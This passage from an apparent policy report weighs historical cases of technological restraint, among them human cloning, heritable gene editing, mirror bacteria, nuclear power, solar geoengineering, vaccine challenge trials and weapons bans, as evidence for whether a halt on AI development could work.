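| Cause | Passes for the American programme, unclear elsewhere | Passes for the American stockpile, unclear elsewhere | Unclear, with fear, low value and lack of skill as rivals to the norm |
| Duration | 57 years in the United States, almost none in the Soviet Union | The same | 81 years without known large-scale use |

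The American renunciation is a sound example of restraint. Nixon ended a working programme against the wishes of his most senior military officers, and there is no good evidence that any later president restarted it, even after the United States learned how badly the Soviet Union had cheated. The renunciation lasted without inspections, probably because the country had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones.

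The Biological Weapons Convention is a much weaker example of restraint. It may have discouraged many governments from starting programmes, but nobody knows how many wanted one. The Soviet Union and South Africa did, and both broke the ban in secret. The Convention's members still have no agreed way to check whether Russia has stopped.

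## Human cloning and heritable gene editing, 1974 to 2026

Nobody has shown that a cloned human exists, and only one scientist has announced the birth of gene-edited babies. The 2023 letter calling for a pause on AI cited both technologies, and so did Aguirre. Both restraints have held almost perfectly, even though a small team with a fertility clinic could attempt either technology. The Soviet biological weapons programme, by comparison, took tens of thousands of staff. But the two cases are hard to use as evidence, because neither technology has been safe enough for many people to want it.

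### The moratorium of 1974

The precedent for restraint on human cloning and heritable gene editing came from biologists who halted some of their own experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In April 1974 he met a group of leading biologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in July they published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments.

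The letter covered only two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Most genetic research carried on as before. The group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to write guidelines, according to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry.

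The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so nobody could know whether everyone complied, but no breach has come to light.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety measures for riskier experiments, including weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They kept a few experiments on hold, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous germs. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces the NIH guidelines of 1976 to this meeting. The NIH began relaxing them within a few years, as the experiments produced no sign of harm.

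The scientists paused work they wanted to do. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, and bacteria were making human insulin for sale by 1982. But waiting seven months did the scientists little harm, because their rivals were waiting too and everyone expected the work to resume. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene broke the later guidelines by using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and later said they had destroyed the results. The moratorium is good evidence that a short pause can work in a small field whose members know each other. The proposed six-month pause on AI would have been about as long, but would have involved companies with far more money at stake.

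### How cloning works and how often it fails

To clone a mammal, a researcher removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA, from an unfertilised egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied. An electric pulse or a chemical starts the egg dividing, and the researcher transfers the embryo to a surrogate mother. A skin or udder cell has switched off many of the genes an embryo needs, and the egg has very little time to switch them on again, so it usually does so incompletely. Most clones therefore die before birth, often because the placenta is faulty, and some of those born alive are ill.

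Dolly the sheep, born near Edinburgh in July 1996 and announced the following February, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The team fused 277 udder cells with eggs and got 29 embryos good enough to transfer. Primates were harder to clone. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by this method, two crab-eating macaques. In 2024 a Chinese team reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They had replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with the same part of an ordinary embryo.

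| Clones | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Survived infancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, from an adult cell | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques, from foetal cells | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Macaques, from adult cells | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkey, with a replaced placenta | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The rhesus result looks the best, at one birth from eleven transfers, but the team had started with 113 embryos, and a single birth is weak evidence of the true rate. For copying a living adult, the relevant result is from the macaques cloned from adult cells. In that work, 42 surrogates produced 22 pregnancies and two births, and both infants soon died.

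### Laws against cloning

Dozens of countries have outlawed reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a baby). Britain banned it in 2001, less than three weeks after a court ruled that the country's existing embryo law did not cover cloned embryos. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol commits the states that have ratified it to a ban.

The United States has no federal ban on human cloning. The House of Representatives passed one in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not, because the bills would also have stopped scientists from cloning embryos for stem-cell research. Some states have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration says that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission, although Congress never explicitly gave it that power.

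The United Nations split over the same question. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and almost no government defended the practice. But the treaty failed because the United States and others also wanted to ban research cloning, a useful activity that begins with the same steps. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against it because they wanted to keep research cloning legal.

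### Why nobody has cloned a person

Cloning could have given a genetically related child to a couple who could not produce eggs or sperm. Some bereaved parents also hoped it would bring back a lost child, though a clone would have been a different child with the same genes. No one has a good estimate of how many people wanted cloning for these reasons. Most infertile couples had better choices. Ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was widely available, and doctors had learned in the early 1990s to inject a single sperm into an egg, which helped many men who had been considered sterile. Others could use a donor or adopt.

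This supports Sandberg's view that the bans succeeded because hardly anyone wanted what they prohibited. But low demand can't be the whole explanation, because a few people tried, or said they did. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never let anyone test the child. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist, said in 2009 that he had transferred cloned embryos to four women and that none had a lasting pregnancy.

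Animal cloning helps to separate the effects of danger and demand. Companies legally clone dogs, cats and horses, and pet owners pay tens of thousands of dollars for the service. The method is still inefficient, but customers accept failed pregnancies in surrogate dogs that no doctor could justify in women.

A low success rate alone would not have stopped human cloning. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed IVF in England, made more than a hundred embryo transfers before 1979, which led to only two live births. They continued because many couples badly wanted the treatment and because a failed transfer usually meant no pregnancy. A failed cloning attempt, by contrast, could end in a late miscarriage or a dying baby.

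The law probably deterred human cloning less than the danger did, but it had some effect. FDA officials visited Clonaid's American laboratory in 2001, and the company agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States. Bans also kept researchers from running the human trials that might have made the method safer, so the law may be partly responsible for the danger that still deters people. It is hard to say how much, but even in monkeys, where no such ban applied, progress took two decades after Dolly and is still poor.

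If the only objection to human cloning were that it harms babies, the refusal to use it would hardly count as technological restraint, because the technology doesn't work. But many of the laws forbid cloning no matter how safe it becomes. No one knows whether these laws would still prevent cloning if a safe method existed.

### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on. It became a practical possibility after 2012, when scientists learned to use CRISPR, a set of molecules that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

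In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had recruited couples in which the father had HIV and the mother did not, and had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which most strains of the virus use to enter cells. Washing the father's sperm could already prevent infection at conception, so the children did not need the edit to be born healthy. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. A third child was born in 2019. He Jiankui told The New York Times (2026) that all three were healthy, but nobody has independently examined them.

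Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. They asked what unmet medical need had justified it, according to Distillations' history podcast *The CRISPR Babies* (2025). In December 2019 a Chinese court found He guilty of illegal medical practice, fined him three million yuan and sentenced him to three years in prison. The rules he had broken were weak, so China strengthened them. Since March 2021 its criminal law has punished implanting an edited or cloned human embryo with up to seven years in prison.

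Scientists agreed less about what should happen next. In March 2019 eighteen of them called in *Nature* for a global moratorium of fixed length, but others preferred to specify conditions under which editing could go ahead. The organisers of an international summit in London in 2023 said that nobody had yet established that heritable editing was safe and that the public debate was unfinished. In May 2025 three professional societies for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. They thought the necessary research would "take much more than a decade", according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

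These positions mostly leave open the possibility of using the technology once it is safe, so better editing tools directly make the restraint harder to maintain.

### Better tools, with limits

That pressure increased in 2026. In an earlier experiment, Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University had found that about half of its embryos failed to properly repair the cut CRISPR made in their DNA, and some lost an entire chromosome. In June, Egli's team posted a study of base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The New York Times reported that the team had found none of the extensive damage associated with CRISPR.

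The version published in *Nature* on 9 September was more sobering. In some experiments every cell of the embryo carried the intended change, but in others base editing altered DNA in unpredictable places. It also caused large deletions, though much less often than CRISPR had, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Some embryos became mosaics, with different DNA in different cells. Clinics can't reliably screen these out, because they can remove only a few cells without destroying the embryo, and those cells may not match the rest. Egli concluded that safe clinical use is not currently possible.

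The embryos also had no disease-causing mutation to correct, as Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, pointed out in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. The study therefore showed that researchers could sometimes make a change accurately, but not that they could cure a disease.

### Who wants edited embryos

Very few couples need embryo editing to avoid a genetic disease. Most carriers can have IVF and choose an embryo without the mutation. Editing has an advantage over this only when every embryo a couple produces would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to such couples. A 2020 report by three scientific academies estimated that there might be up to 200 such couples in India for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia,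 and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

Enhancement could attract far more customers. Max Berry, co-founder of a biotech company, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that heritable editing was "only for enhancement", and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped organise the meeting, wants them because he expects AI to destroy the world and hopes a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing it.

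Nobody can supply such babies now. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence intelligence, each usually by a tiny amount, and Egli thinks researchers could probably edit only three or four, perhaps five, in one embryo. Embryo screening is a substitute here too. Nucleus Genomics already screens IVF embryos and predicts their height and intelligence, though geneticists have criticised its predictions for traits such as IQ as inaccurate. The company will fund the next stage of Egli's research because the federal government does not pay for research on human embryos.

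### Companies and the American rider

For about a decade, the U.S. Congress has blocked trials of embryo editing in people through a paragraph in its yearly spending bill. A company normally must apply to the FDA before testing a new treatment on people, and can begin after 30 days if the agency does not object. The paragraph forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application involving an embryo with a heritable modification. The law treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never begin.

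The rider lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 House Democrats left it out of a draft bill and then restored it, although one of their leaders, Nita Lowey, complained that it ruled out every application regardless of merit (Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019)). The bill for fiscal year 2027 contains it again. According to *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, by the FDA lawyers Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), that bill passed on 4 June 2026, the day The New York Times reported Egli's first results.

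At least three American companies took up embryo editing in 2025. Bootstrap Bio stopped operating late that year, and Manhattan Genomics closed soon after announcing its scientific advisers. WIRED attributed the closures to money problems and internal conflict, according to an excerpt published by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started a successor called Origin Genomics in March 2026 and said it would work only in the United States and follow US law. The third company, Preventive, is still doing research. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

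The companies' plans suggest that the rider does restrain them somewhat, since they would have little reason to look for a clinic abroad if they saw no obstacle at home. Bootstrap Bio considered human trials in Honduras, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates. But an outside rival of this kind needs only one permissive country, and He Jiankui showed that one determined scientist can be enough. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that a well-funded team working abroad could "probably get this done" in one to two years.

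Patents are a less familiar barrier. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and a related method, prohibits its licensees from using them to make heritable changes in people. This could deter a company that needs investors and wants to sell its service openly, but it would do little to stop a secret experiment.

Opinion among scientists may also be shifting. In a 2026 article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist described hearing from researchers who privately favour a looser approach but are afraid to say so. These anecdotes don't show how most scientists feel, but they suggest that researchers' fear for their reputations helps keep the restraint in place.

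### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for instance, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it escaped and found enough food, it could spread through people, animals and plants.

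Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily. But following their call is still voluntary, and they have not settled where a ban should begin. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery would help chemists produce them, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

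*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Restraint is easier this early because no company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, and few careers depend on them. Researchers are also giving up little for now, because chemists can make many mirror molecules without a living cell. The case shows that scientists can recognise a danger and stop before they reach it, but not yet that they will keep to that decision when the work is easy.

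### Cloning and editing on the five tests

Human reproductive cloning passes the existence test, because many countries have banned it by statute. It probably passes on behaviour too, since nobody has produced a verified human clone in the three decades since Dolly's birth. It mostly fails on temptation, because the likely customers were few, most had better ways to have a child, and the procedure would have harmed many of the babies. Danger and weak demand therefore explain more of the absence of human clones than the law does. The restraint has lasted well, but nobody has yet had both a strong reason to break it and a method good enough to try.

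Heritable editing also passes the tests of existence and behaviour, with one known breach that produced three children. The temptation to prevent disease is real for a small number of families. The temptation to enhance children may be much larger, but no one can yet do it. The result on cause is mixed, because the rider keeps trials out of the United States and has sent companies looking abroad, but the risk of harm would deter most doctors even without it. The restraint survived both He's experiment and the first wave of companies, though two of those companies failed for unrelated reasons and the restraint has not yet been tested by the arrival of a safe technique.

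## Nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that infect volunteers

Some countries and professions have held back technologies that could be worth billions of dollars a year. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, studied nuclear power, artificial cooling of the planet and faster vaccine trials because so much was at stake in each. These cases avoid the main objection to using human cloning as an example, which is that hardly anyone wanted it.

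AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick a promising one and work out how much value people gave up and why.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough orders of magnitude for the three cases:

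| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Solar geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic |

Most of this value would have gone to society at large, not to the decision-makers. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, considers this the biggest reason to doubt the cases. He can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

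### Did regulation make American reactors ten times dearer?

Korzekwa writes that safety oversight raised the cost of building a nuclear plant in the United States by a factor of ten. The increase is well documented. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity or less, in 2010 dollars, and that plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. It is much less certain that regulation caused all of the increase.

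Regulation caused a good deal of it. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators also changed the rules for plants already under construction, so crews had to tear out finished work. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers found thousands of cases where two components got in each other's way, and each time they had to document the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for approval.

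A 1980 study cited by IFP estimated that new rules between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s had raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent. Changes after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 added perhaps 10 per cent to labour costs and 15 per cent to materials. Together these increases about triple the cost. That leaves roughly another threefold increase to explain, although neither estimate covers the rules of the later 1970s.

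The most detailed study of the causes is by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Regulation could explain much of that, since engineers and supervisors handle the extra checks. But the team could separate the causes for only one component, the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Direct interference from safety checks accounted for about 30 per cent of the rise in its cost from 1976 to 2017.

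IFP treats this 30 per cent as a minimum for whole plants between 1976 and 1988. The study doesn't support that, because it covered only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total costs. The rest of the increase came from new designs and falling productivity, which safety rules also influenced. Poor management contributed too. Construction workers were unproductive for about three-quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

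Costs also rose where the government was keen on nuclear power. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, but Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that its construction costs at least doubled between the 1960s and the 2000s. They attribute much of the increase to France's decision around the 1980s to replace a proven American design with its own. Their later correction cites French auditors who put recent construction costs at over $10,000 per kilowatt.

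South Korea is the only country where costs seem to have fallen steadily, to about a quarter of the American level, but its figures come from the utility and nobody has independently audited them. In China, costs halved by the early 2000s and then stayed level. Liu and colleagues credit stable rules, cheap state finance and domestically made components. Changing the rules during construction may therefore have done more damage than the strictness of the rules.

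Regulation was probably a major cause of the tenfold American increase, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused all of it. Part of what looks like restraint in the United States was the unintended result of bad construction management.

### What countries gave up by rejecting nuclear power

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates what the United States lost by not using more nuclear power. If reactors could produce electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, moving a fifth of the country's supply from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would almost disappear and they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. The lower figures are now more relevant, because coal's share of American electricity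 fell from 45 to 20 per cent between 2010 and 2022, and gas replaced much of it.

Germany is a clearer case, because it closed reactors it had already built and paid for. Angela Merkel's government decided to phase them out after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and the last ones shut in April 2023. A study that Heninger cites found that closing about half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, while saving $0.2 billion by avoiding nuclear waste and accident risk.

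Italy rejected nuclear power for longer. In 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, voters backed the anti-nuclear side in a referendum, and the last two plants closed in 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94 per cent of voters rejected them in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. The ban was easier to live with because Italy still imported nuclear electricity. It became one of Europe's largest consumers of power from its neighbours' reactors, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

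Italy is now ending the ban. On 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that lets the government write rules for licensing, safety, waste and the choice of sites. The law doesn't authorise any reactor. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare* reported that in November the energy minister promised draft rules by the end of the year, well before the October 2027 deadline. The French state utility EDF and its Italian partners hope to have a first small reactor running in Italy by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026).

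About 55 per cent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant in a June 2026 survey, so public opinion may no longer be the main obstacle. The main obstacle could now be cost, which industry estimates put at €3 billion to €6 billion for a small 300-megawatt reactor, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt. At that price, Italy might not build any reactors even if it lifted its ban.

The revival extends beyond Italy. More than 30 countries have pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Part of the new demand comes from data centres, including those that run AI. Amazon has invested in small reactors, and Constellation Energy agreed to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island and sell all its electricity to Microsoft, according to C3 News Mag. Data centres are only one cause. Heinberg (2026), in *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End*, is sceptical of the new designs but notes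 that American opinion has warmed to nuclear power. He also points to the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which held up nearly a fifth of world oil shipments and led governments to look for alternatives.

### Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the version researchers discuss most, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would cool the planet as a large volcanic eruption does. In his AI Impacts case study, Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

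No single decision-maker would receive more than a small fraction of that benefit. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global figure. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for a similar price or less, and an oil company would gain little.

The global figure is very uncertain because it assumes that the method would prevent most of the damage from climate change. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that wealth and better infrastructure already protect people from much of that damage, which would leave less for geoengineering to prevent. Heninger considers geoengineering's risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Many scientists disagree. Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, reports that more than 40 experts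 called geoengineering extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences. If they are right, declining to use it is ordinary good sense and doesn't count as technological restraint.

Scientists restrained research on geoengineering before anyone was ready to use it. Until 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on the subject, partly because many feared that the research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, argued for studying geoengineering, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year on it.

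Governments agreed to limit geoengineering experiments at a 2010 United Nations meeting on biodiversity in Japan. The decision was not legally binding and made an exception for small controlled studies, and the United States has never joined the convention behind it. An opinion article on Common Dreams (2010) overstated the decision by reporting that 193 countries had adopted a moratorium on such experiments.

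Opponents have been more effective at stopping individual experiments:

- The British project SPICE planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above an airfield. Its leaders cancelled the test in 2012, after campaigners objected and a dispute arose over a patent application by people involved in the project.
- Harvard's SCoPEx team planned to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust in the stratosphere. In 2021 it called off a test flight in Sweden that would have released nothing, after the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024.
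- Researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, in 2024 to study how to brighten clouds. The city council stopped them within weeks.

These tests were far too small to affect the climate. Heninger argues that blocking them also blocks any later use, because governments won't deploy a method that nobody has tested. The campaign group Geoengineering Monitor replies that small tests don't necessarily show what large-scale use would do. Both points are reasonable, and together they mean it would be hard ever to show that the method is safe.

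Private companies are less exposed to this pressure because they don't depend on research grants or university committees. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons containing sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Mexico announced a ban on such experiments after the company launched two balloons there. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles and says it would use them only under contract to governments. That year, a British government agency announced nearly £57 million for research that includes small outdoor experiments.

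By contrast, Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Offenders in Florida face up to five years in prison. Some supporters of these bans believe that aircraft already spray the public with secret chemicals. The laws could stop a company from launching balloons in those states, but not in neighboring ones.

### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine

In an ordinary late-stage trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a much smaller number of volunteers and can get an answer in about two months. Korzekwa counts at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so Heninger's claim that they have been "regulated into almost non-existence" is too strong.

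Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?* recounts how three academics proposed challenge trials early in the pandemic to speed up the vaccines. About 38,000 people from 166 countries offered to take part. The AI Impacts case study estimates that the trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, which would have saved about 100,000 lives and been worth $0.8–1.8 trillion in the United States alone. A second method in the same study, based on how much monthly deaths fell once vaccines were available, gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives saved.

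Even a two-month saving looks optimistic. Researchers first have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that causes only mild illness, which takes at least eight months according to the case study. The study's estimate assumes they could have finished this by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began, but they would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the disease. If they had started when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, the preparation would have ended in September and the trial in November, the same month Pfizer published results from its ordinary trial.

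Heninger also considers skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to patients. This would have been much more dangerous for the volunteers but might have saved six months, an estimate he calls very speculative. A more hopeful study, cited in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, put the saving at one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. Some critics thought the trials unnecessary. One, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2020), pointed out in June 2020 that close to 100,000 people a day were already testing positive, enough for an ordinary trial.

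British officials approved the first COVID-19 challenge trial on 17 February 2021, according to Burrell's *First, Do Harm*. It began in March, three months after Britain started vaccinating the public. Researchers infected unvaccinated young adults to find a suitable dose of the virus, which a vaccine trial would have needed first, but they did not test a vaccine.

Heninger attributes much of the delay to ethics boards, the committees that must approve medical research on people. Congress established the American system in 1974, after a series of scandals that included the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. A board is likely to be blamed for approving a harmful trial, but it gets little credit for approving a useful one and isn't penalized for refusing. This is a good explanation of why boards are cautious, but the case study includes no example of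 a board turning down a COVID-19 challenge trial, so their role in this delay is an inference.

### Can one industry stop while the rest carry on?

Heninger uses these cases to answer people who think that halting AI would require a global police state or leave humanity poor and stagnant. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, he imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not start and finish another nuclear plant until 2023. That person might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse. What happened was that reactors became too expensive to build while other industries kept growing.

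This argument holds up well for nuclear power, though it helped that the country could use coal and gas instead. Halting a technology with no close substitute would probably cost much more.

Heninger also argues that a halt in one leading country can slow a whole field. He writes that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and that if regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. He observes that countries still build reactors to designs developed before 1970. But Aris (2025) reports in *China powers ahead in nuclear while US reactor ambitions stall* that in December 2025 China was building 26 reactors and the United States none. China has also developed advanced models of its own. The American halt may have slowed the invention of new kinds of reactor, but it didn't stop China from becoming better at building reactors.

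Korzekwa also concludes from the three cases that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them, and that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. Korzekwa adds that preventing a technology's use slows its improvement, because builders normally learn to cut costs through practice.

The evidence for these lessons is reasonable, but it comes mostly from restraints within one country or one profession. Italy's ban on nuclear power had no effect on France. The taboo on geoengineering research depended on a small community of scientists, and one prestigious member was able to break it. Investors from outside that community now fund some of the research. Korzekwa doubts that a similar taboo would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field.

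### Scores on the five tests

| Test | Nuclear power | Solar geoengineering | Challenge trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Passes in Italy and Germany; the United States had costly rules but no national ban | Passes, mainly as a professional norm, with a few recent state bans | Partly passes: boards can refuse a trial, but no general ban exists |
| Behaviour | Passes | Passes, apart from tiny private releases | Partly passes: dozens went ahead |
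| Temptation | Strong in Germany, less certain where reactors were still to be built | Possibly enormous for the world, modest for any one country | Large for the public, smaller for drug companies |
| Cause | Passes in Germany and Italy, mixed in the United States | Passes for outdoor experiments, unclear for use | Weak for COVID-19, since preparation took so long |
| Duration | 39 years in Italy, now ending | Decades, but weakening since 2006 | Since 1974, with exceptions throughout |

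Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors is the best evidence in this section that a country will give up something valuable, because the reactors worked and were cheap to run. But Germany could burn more coal or buy electricity abroad, and no rival threatened its security by keeping reactors.

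## What research on arms control says about when restraint works

Arms control is a harder test of restraint than energy policy, because a government that gives up a weapon may make its country easier to attack, a risk Germany didn't face when it closed its reactors. It is also the only field in which researchers have compared dozens of cases. They mostly agree that states hold back from weapons they can do without, and limit more valuable ones mainly when they can see what their rivals are doing. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests.

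### Two lists of factors

Two legal scholars used past attempts at arms control to work out which weapons are easy to restrict. One of them, Sean Watts, lists six criteria, which Scharre and Lamberth summarise. States resist limits on a weapon that is effective, that their forces already use widely, or that causes wounds army doctors know how to treat. They are more willing to limit a weapon that public campaigns have made notorious. Powerful states often try to restrict weapons that would disrupt the existing order, but they rarely succeed. Attempts to restrict new weapons have had mixed results.

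Crootof's *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) identifies eight factors that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Four concern the weapon: it causes needless suffering, it can't spare civilians, it has not proved useful in war, and other weapons can do the same job. The other four concern the ban: it is narrow and clear, builds on an earlier rule, has public support, and attracts enough states, including those that make the weapon. Both scholars treat how effective the weapon is as the most important factor.

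Scharre and Lamberth reduce these lists to desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel wounds, harm to civilians and the risk of setting off a war or an arms race. Feasibility has four parts:

- whether the rule draws a clear line
- whether armed forces can actually obey it
- whether states can tell if others are obeying it
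- how many states have to agree

They also argue that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. In their view, armies keep to a rule in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate.

### Lasers, gas and submarines

Blinding lasers were easy to ban because states gave up very little. The ban, which states adopted in 1995, covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies can still disable an enemy with "dazzlers", lasers that blind people for a short time. Twenty years later, no state had used a banned laser in war, and Crootof, writing in Lawfare, called the ban by far the most successful on a new type of weapon. But Crootof considers it a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons.

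Poison gas seemed more valuable at first. In 1899 European states banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters and argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

In the Second World War all the major powers had gas, but they hardly used it against each other. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to fear of retaliation and the knowledge that gas would not win battles. Japan did use it against China, which had none. Scharre and Lamberth also borrow the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a rule without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. But a clear rule can't be enough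 on its own, since the 1899 ban on gas was also fairly simple and collapsed within a year of the outbreak of the First World War.

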